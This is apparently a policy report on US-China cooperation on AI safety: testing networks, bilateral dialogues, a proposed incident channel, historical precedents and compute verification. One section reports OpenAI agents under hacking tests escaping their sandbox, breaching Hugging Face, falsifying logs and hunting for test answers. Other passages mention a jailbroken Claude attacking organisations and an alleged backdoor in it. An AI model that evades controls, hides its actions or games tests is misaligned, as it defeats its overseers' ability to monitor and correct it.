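Governments have cooperated more practically on testing than at the summits. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes to develop common methods. China was not a member, though it later set up an association to represent Chinese AI safety institutions abroad. In one exercise led by Singapore, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

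The network survived the change of government in Washington, but in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 in 2026 suggests that technical cooperation between allies still works, although it does not oblige developers to fix the problems that testers find.

The United Nations General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create two bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence but does not recommend policies or cover military AI. The assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Any government can take part, but the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules.

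China has also proposed a forum of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it announced in July 2025 and which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as part of a longer effort, described in East View Press' *AI for good*, that includes a 2024 UN resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It is unclear how far these partnerships have turned the proposal into a working organisation.

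### What other countries have gained

Countries without frontier developers have mainly gained information and a place in the discussion. Kenya, for example, belongs to the testing network, and experts from many smaller countries sit on the UN panel. China offers training, translation tools and open-weight models, which are more immediately useful to a poor country than a declaration but may also make it more dependent on Chinese technology.

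Some countries have influence because they control part of the supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In November 2026 the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers jointly supported international governance of military AI and a UN role in it, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls. The Dutch minister opposed an American bill to tighten those controls and said his country would make its own decisions on them.

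No country other than the United States and China has gained a reliable way to stop a dangerous model, or even to learn about one quickly. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up would not have helped Australia, because it covers only warnings between those two governments.

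### Why the Geneva talks failed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the two governments' first dialogue on AI. They produced no joint statement, no project and no date for a second meeting.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that China tends to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". This suspicion is reasonable, since the United States was already denying China chips, but American officials could not easily raise a danger without seeming to look for another way to hold China back.

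The two governments had also come to the talks with different priorities. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated AI as a security problem. The foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America led China's delegation, with support from the technical ministries, which suggests that Beijing cared at least as much about steadying the relationship as about AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude that delegations should pair senior officials with technical experts.

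The Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But in their accounts of it, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. China also wanted the UN at the centre of global governance, which the United States did not endorse.

Two of Biden's former officials disagree about whether the Chinese side really found the risks abstract. Sullivan thought so, because Chinese policy focused on using AI in the economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in the most advanced AI or ignorant of its dangers. He said that China had not chosen to fall behind, and that leaders of its top laboratories had complained about a shortage of compute. The meeting would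 probably have achieved little either way, because an American election was six months away and China had reason to wait for the result.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and American accounts of the statement agree. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), for example, describes it in nearly the same words as the White House.

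The promise covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, though news reports often describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might rely heavily on that recommendation.

Neither government gave up much by making the statement. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022, and there is no sign that China wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no means of verification, and outsiders would find it very hard to inspect the software in a nuclear command system. It was valuable mostly as a precedent, because it showed that the two leaders could agree on something about AI. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found its officials uninterested,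 and the second round of talks never reached the agenda.

### How Mythos revived the talks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from public release. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving plans for an emergency channel. They said the discussions took place before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

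Mythos changed the American position. It gave the administration a concrete danger to discuss with China, since a criminal group with a similar model could attack banks and hospitals in either country. It also made American officials more confident in their lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the model a step change in power and said that because the United States was ahead, it could discuss AI with China. An administration that saw AI as a race it had to win could therefore present talks as a sign of strength.

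The change was sudden. Around that time, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance.

The evidence about Beijing is thinner and comes largely from Americans. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", but despair at falling behind is not the same as concern about safety. Beijing had other reasons to talk. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that it wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Mythos was probably another reason, because it could break into Chinese systems and Chinese companies could not examine it.

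Some Chinese commentators later said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race after China formed its 28 partnerships. That cannot explain why the talks revived, because Trump and Xi had agreed to them two months before the Shanghai conference.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit presented the trip as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

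Trump and Bessent described the AI discussions in interviews instead. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, saying the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists.

Both governments can discuss criminals without admitting that their own conduct is dangerous, but this leaves out spying, sabotage and military use by the governments themselves. Fudan University's analysis identifies another difference in aims. Bessent also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". China could hardly accept a safety dialogue on those terms.

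### Washington, September 2026

The first dialogue session took place between 20 and 23 September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some reports describe the session planned for November as the first, but the White House also called it the "next exchange". The September session came more than two years after Geneva, a gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable given how fast AI had developed.

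Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except in a few places:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
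| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| The new term | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

The entries in the last row come from other statements. The White House claimed the leaders had agreed to say "SI" instead of "AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The ministry kept using "AI" in its own text.

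The disagreement about "super intelligence" matters because researchers reserve the word for a future system far more capable than people. If an ordinary AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, an American official who wanted to avoid reporting it could claim that the channel covered only superintelligent systems. Both governments probably mean the same thing by the term for now, but they would be wise to define it before an incident.

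The leaders also differed in tone, and possibly in policy. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control.

The United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits on its own work.

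Holding the AI talks within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He can speak for their presidents, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and chips. Before the dialogue began, MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping export controls out of it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had also suggested separate meetings for chip disputes, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The governments could still separate the subjects on the agenda, but the same two people would negotiate both.

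### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on rented chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

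VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting included this understanding. The public therefore has only an American official's description of it. In that respect it is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, although it covers much more.

Bessent's description also contains two different rules. The self-steering drones used in Ukraine might break a rule that humans must be involved in every military decision, but they would probably be allowed if the rule covers only major actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

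The Chinese and US armed forces both have reasons to prefer the narrower version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. He was describing Xi's views for him, as he had with the new name and the claim that China wanted to leave AI alone. Xi may well agree in private, but it would be risky to plan around a commitment that China has not stated.

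### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

China's commerce ministry said in September that the next dialogue would take place before the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). By early December, neither government seemed to have publicly confirmed that the session had taken place. It could have happened quietly, since officials announced the first session only afterwards.

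The incident channel is also unproven, with no public record of either government using it. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, which implies that it was not yet running. In the same speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

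Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The known agenda is trade. They still have to settle planned tariff cuts and decide what happens when their truce expires on 10 January.

For AI, the G20 summit in Miami is mainly an opportunity for the two presidents to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing or announce that the incident channel is open. A strong joint G20 text on AI rules looks unlikely because the host rejects global regulation.

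### Global rules or a deal between two powers

At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. Two months earlier, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

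Trump accepts talks with China and says he would support "reasonable" rules, as long as they do not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He objects mainly to rules that an international body could apply to American companies. This position suits the United States, which leads in AI and has more bargaining power in a private negotiation than in an assembly where every state has one vote.

China's position suits it for similar reasons. It has many partners in the Global South. A UN process would probably give Beijing a place to criticise American export controls and be slow to limit Chinese developers. On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). But China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

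When a reporter asked Guo in September whether a dialogue with Washington marked a change in China's approach, he replied that China supported the UN's role and was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Both governments are therefore open to a bilateral agreement, but their positions leave much less room for a global body with real powers. Washington openly rejects such a body. Beijing calls for a central UN role but has not publicly offered to let UN inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

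### Whether relations or alarm came first

Better relations between the United States and China have not been enough on their own to produce progress on AI. Biden and Xi were repairing the relationship when their officials met in Geneva, but the Chinese delegation did not appear to share American fears, and the talks made no progress. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea in 2025, but no AI dialogue followed. The main change before May 2026 was the arrival of Mythos.

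The 2026 agreements seem to have depended on better relations between the United States and China as well as on alarm about Mythos. Trump already had a visit to Beijing planned, the first by an American president in nine years, which gave the two governments an occasion to discuss AI, and both wanted to preserve the truce. Had Mythos appeared in late 2022, when China had cut off military talks over Taiwan, officials might have been just as worried but had no one on the other side to talk to.

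The Lima statement fits this pattern less well. Relations were uncertain after Trump's election, and no new AI system had alarmed both governments. They could still agree because neither wanted to act differently from what they were promising. Governments may need neither alarm nor good relations to make promises that require so little change, and most of the agreements so far have been of this kind.

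This is a judgement based on few cases. If the trade truce lapses in January and the AI dialogue continues, shared alarm probably supports the talks more strongly than the events of 2026 suggest.

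## Which forms of cooperation can survive rivalry

Most of the promises governments have made about AI so far require little of them. Going further would mean American and Chinese officials or engineers working together, and almost any joint project could also help one side's military or spies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) offers a way to tell which projects are worth that risk.

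### A test for joint work

Bucknall and his co-authors look for four dangers in any joint project. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply the test to four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Effect on AI abilities | Secrets at risk | Openings for harm |
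|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Little, if the checks only confirm what both sides already know | Details of chips and data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
| Shared standards, including standards for incident reports | Almost none, because standards write down existing knowledge | Few, if the parties avoid sensitive subjects | Rules that favour one side's companies |
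| Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster | Some, because the same tools can help build stronger models | Possibly details of national systems | Misuse of the computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Some, because ways of drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it | Many in cybersecurity, few in subjects such as bias | Access to models and testing systems |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and shared standards than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against the latter two. Their ranking compares risks but not benefits, so the safest project may not be the most useful.

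Researching verification together is much easier than accepting inspections, and it can prepare the way for them. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating the explosions' size. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of tests. They had signed it in 1974 but not ratified it, largely because the United States doubted that it could check Soviet compliance.

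Cooperation on evaluations could survive rivalry if the United States and China discussed methods and kept the results to themselves. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that they compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing specialist knowledge of biology or the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data. Work on nuclear risk shows how methods might be separated from results. Since April 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The United States could hardly share those test results with Beijing, but the work also produced filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and Anthropic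 and the agency are sharing the method behind them with other developers.

A project that passes a technical test can still fail politically. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a poll of seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in unofficial AI safety dialogues. Participants rated twelve possible topics for talks. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts, so the poll doesn't show what experts in general think.

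The two governments could also exchange ideas without any joint project. MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" talks, in which each government describes its own precautions without making them depend on what the other does. Such talks can survive considerable hostility, because a government that walks out loses some information but has no reason to drop its precautions. But they cannot produce restraint that a government would accept only if its rival did too.

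### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is the form of cooperation closest to existing. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, contains one of the more detailed designs. The paper, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would carry only technical information about shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals. Officials would use it regularly between emergencies, so that they would already have practice when one occurred.

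The channel depends on domestic reporting, because a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical incidents, but they generally have 15 days to do so, and they report to a state office. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need national reporting rules before they could agree on when to warn each other.

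They would then need a threshold for what counts as an incident. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Triolo expects a lower threshold, which an AI agent breaking into a website in the other country would meet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. The lower threshold would produce many trivial messages and more chances for embarrassment. With the higher one, the line might go unused for years, and staff would forget how to use it. It is probably sensible to have both, with a regular exchange about minor incidents and an immediate call for dangerous ones. The IAPS design also has several tiers.

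A threshold works only if both sides mean the same thing by its terms. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests borrowing the categories of the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and children. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, an earlier IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, also starts with shared definitions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found areas of strong and moderate overlap to build on. But the two sides may use similar words with different aims. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel warns that such phrases can refer to protecting users or to protecting a state against foreign threats.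 If a chatbot began telling Chinese users about the Tiananmen killings, officials in Beijing might well call it a loss of control, while American officials would not.

Each end also needs a named contact. The existing military line between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, which is far too slow for software that can attack hundreds of targets in an afternoon. They suggest the State Department, with help from CAISI, for the United States, and the foreign ministry, with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, for China. The pairing is an attempt to solve a problem Asia Society found in both governments, where the people who understand frontier models have little authority and report to officials who lack that understanding. CAISI, for example, has most of Washington's testing expertise but no power over companies, and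 in April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days. Xiao would start modestly, with designated contact points in the relevant agencies.

A useful first message would include when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether it was still going on and how to stop it. It is harder to decide whether to describe the software flaw that the AI exploited. The victim needs to know about the flaw to close it, but if nobody has published a fix, an American official who described it to Beijing might be handing it to Chinese intelligence. Chinese officials would have the same worry about the NSA. The safest course is to ask the software's maker to issue a fix first, although this leaves the victim exposed a little longer.

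Afterwards the two sides would meet to work out what had happened. Godek and Elmgren include this kind of review among the four functions of their proposed dialogue. It matters because it is the only chance either side has to find out whether the other's first message was true.

### If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their work by falsifying logs.

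Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. METR, which later studied their behaviour, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. They were apparently not trying to damage anything.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

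Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company that hosts AI models. By 16 July its investigators would have known that hundreds of coordinated agents had broken in and covered their tracks, which would look like a well-organised intelligence operation. A Chinese official calls the American contact, who has heard nothing because OpenAI does not yet know that it is involved. If she has checked with every agency that might have ordered the attack, she can say that her government did not, but she can't say that no American company was involved. Four days later she calls back to say that OpenAI caused the attack by accident.

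Her message would be true, but it would sound like a cover story. Spies do use security testing as a pretext, as GTG-1002 did when its operators persuaded Claude to attack real organisations. How much the message should change a Chinese official's mind depends on how often the United States would send the same message falsely. Say he first thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an accident. The Americans would always report a real accident as an accident, and he believes they would also claim an accident after half of their deliberate attacks. The chance that it really was one is then

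0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5),

or 33 percent. If he believed they would risk the lie after only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, it would be 83 percent. The same words from the same contact are worth far more when lying is likely to be found out. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, makes the point about the whole channel: it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

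OpenAI could offer its internal records as proof, but these would also show how its unreleased model hacks, which the US government would be very reluctant to let China see. An independent review might be a compromise. OpenAI commissioned one from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. OpenAI had also missed several warning signs, and its agents had entered other companies' systems (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). A Chinese investigator would be suspicious of any review that left this out.

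The Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, would be harder still between rivals. Few details are public. Australia is an American ally and could complain openly without anyone fearing a war. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese province, officials in Beijing would have worried that an American company now held records on Chinese citizens, and the agent's motives would have made little difference. They would have wanted proof that OpenAI had deleted any copies, which is nearly impossible to give. They might also have refused to say which records were stolen, since American intelligence could learn from a list which ones China considered sensitive.

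Both cases expose a gap in the IAPS design. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile, state-backed attacks through a separate channel, which makes sense because neither side will discuss its spying on a safety hotline. But for the first few days, nobody can tell which kind of incident has occurred. The contacts would need permission to give a warning before they knew who was responsible, and to correct it later without the correction being treated as an admission of bad faith.

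The channel would also be weakest when the victim had not noticed the incident. If American officials learned that an AI agent had quietly entered a Chinese network, a voluntary agreement would give them little reason to disclose an embarrassing fact that Beijing might never discover. Regularly telling each other about minor incidents might build the habit, but nobody has tried it.

### What earlier agreements achieved

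In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed, crowded and sometimes collided with each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required both navies to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met every year, mostly out of public view, to review complaints. Incidents became less frequent, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped.

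The agreement did not prevent every collision. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through those waters. The agreement covered how captains behaved and could not settle this legal dispute, which the governments resolved the following year.

The 1972 agreement suited ships unusually well. A captain can see which ship hit his, and both navies had valuable vessels to lose and officers who obeyed orders. They also had plenty of incidents to discuss at their meetings each year. An AI agent has no equivalent of a ship's flag to show who is responsible for it. It may be working for a company, a criminal or a state, or against the wishes of whoever started it.

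The United States and China signed a weaker agreement in 1998, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up meetings about safety at sea but contained no detailed rules of behaviour. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh. China cancelled the maritime meetings, among other talks, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed in April 2024.

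Godek and Elmgren take this agreement as a model for AI, because the meetings have survived when they were regular and narrow in scope and both sides saw some use in them. The meetings have resumed after each crisis but have done little during one. Some American analysts also think China never wanted encounters near its coast to be too safe, since the danger discourages American ships and planes from coming close. A country behind in AI might similarly decide that its rival's fear of accidents is useful.

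The third precedent involves the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because it wanted fewer accidental explosions anywhere and could explain an early lock without revealing how its bombs worked. It is unclear how much this contributed to the locks the Soviet Union later used.

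The idea was not always so easy to share. The New York Times reported in 2007 that American officials had considered giving Pakistan such locks after September 2001 but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons.

AI safety tools could run into both obstacles. Chinese officials already suspect hidden access in American models. In 2026, according to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. AI is also a harder case because some safety methods make models more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues cite training a model on human judgements of its answers, which made models better behaved and more useful. A safety idea that can be explained in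 a published paper and does little else to improve the model is the closest equivalent to an early lock.

### How governments could check limits on training

An incident channel asks neither side to hold back. An agreement to limit training would, and each government would want to verify that the other was complying. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second × share of time in useful work × duration.

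An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. If each chip does useful work 40 percent of the time, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need 29 days. An inspector enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to know how many chips a developer had and what it had done with them.

Counting chips is the easier part because few factories make them. Inspectors could start from production records and serial numbers and ask each owner to account for its share. The count would miss smuggled chips, whose number nobody has reliably estimated, and chips already scattered among many owners. China would also have to open the records of the factories that make Huawei's processors, and it has good reason to keep those records from the United States, which is trying to restrict the processors.

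On a visit to a data centre, inspectors could check the number of chips and how they are connected, since a large training run needs very fast links between them. They could also learn about the building's security. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. Data centre inspectors could likewise carry only approved instruments. The treaty also shows that such arrangements may not last, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia the following year.

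A rival can estimate a data centre's power use without permission. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment that a site this size needs. But the rival can learn little from power use about what the chips are doing, because a data centre that serves chatbot users can draw as much as one that is training the next model. A government could also hide a smaller site inside an industrial area.

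To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to check the computations. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. Chips would record occasional fingerprints of the model as it trained, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would choose some segments at random, repeat them and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They would not need to repeat much. If a developer had falsified 2 percent of the segments, a check of 100 would find at least one false segment with a probability of

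1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰,

or about 87 percent.

For this method to work, the chips must resist tampering, and the inspectors' computers must reproduce the training closely enough to distinguish cheating from small rounding differences. Developers would also have to let someone rerun part of their most valuable work, presumably in a building that neither side could secretly control. Even then, the method covers only the chips that a country has declared.

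Satellite pictures, customs records, power data and human inspectors rely on familiar techniques, so governments could use them soon if they agreed on access. Together they could probably reveal a very large undeclared data centre. Other verification methods need more research. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called methods for verifying compute "nascent" and thought they would need backup from simpler measures, such as spot checks on chip shipments. They judged mathematical proofs of safety to be severely underdeveloped for language models. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, were somewhat more hopeful. They described six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, and concluded that states could eventually verify compliance by combining them. But they added that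 many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. None of this research shows how two hostile intelligence services would fare against each other in practice.

### Whether rivals could agree to slow down

Proposals to pace AI development, such as the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", need this kind of checking to cover China as well as American companies. Kimmel describes a more specific proposal, Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their compute and pause training by 2029.

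A modest chance of catching a cheat can be enough to change the incentives. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a government gets 4 if both sides hold back, 5 if it races while its rival holds back, and 2 if both race. Let d be the chance that the rival notices the cheating in time and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, which is less than 4 when d is above one-third. Verification at that level would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but each government would still need to trust its rival to hold back. Suppose d is one-half, and a government that holds back while its rival cheats gets 2 if it notices in time and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back would then make sense only if the government put the chance of its rival's restraint at two-thirds or more, the same threshold as in the earlier example.

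Proving a violation in time would be difficult. Leads in frontier AI have lasted only months, so inspectors who took a year would be too late. A limit on computation also weakens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years developers could stay within an unchanged limit and still build a model that would once have needed eight times as much. The two governments would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

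Critics also cite history as a reason to expect evasion. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because each side would have had to accept the other's judgement of its intentions. A limit on training would depend less on judging intentions, since it concerns chips and computations. However, proof of a secret training run would usually be in the rival's territory, whereas either side could find proof of trade-secret theft on its own computers.

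The other objection is that any limit favours somebody. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. At that ratio, a common ceiling of four times China's current level would cut America's computing power by three-quarters while letting China quadruple its own. Halving both countries' computing power would keep China just as far behind, proportionally, for as long as the agreement lasted. Japan accepted a lower limit on battleships than Britain and the United States in 1922, came to resent it, and gave notice twelve years later that it was leaving the treaty.

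China has shown no sign of accepting second place in AI. Kimmel thinks it may see a proposed pause as a covert way to contain it. Kimmel compares this to nuclear weapons, where China seems to be building up its arsenal to match the United States before it will discuss limits. Americans fear that a pause would let Chinese laboratories catch up by copying existing systems. Limits on dangerous steps, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human review, might divide the two sides less than limits on the size of AI systems, but would be much harder to check from outside.

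Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. He is probably right about the next year or two. But Aalok Mehta was also right in the spring of 2026 that almost nobody in Washington supported formal AI talks, and Mythos changed the policy shortly afterwards. If a worse shock made both leaders want a limit, they would want it within weeks, but the technology to verify it could still be years away. That is a good reason to start the joint research now, while it commits neither government to anything.

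## How planners combine these uncertainties into scenarios

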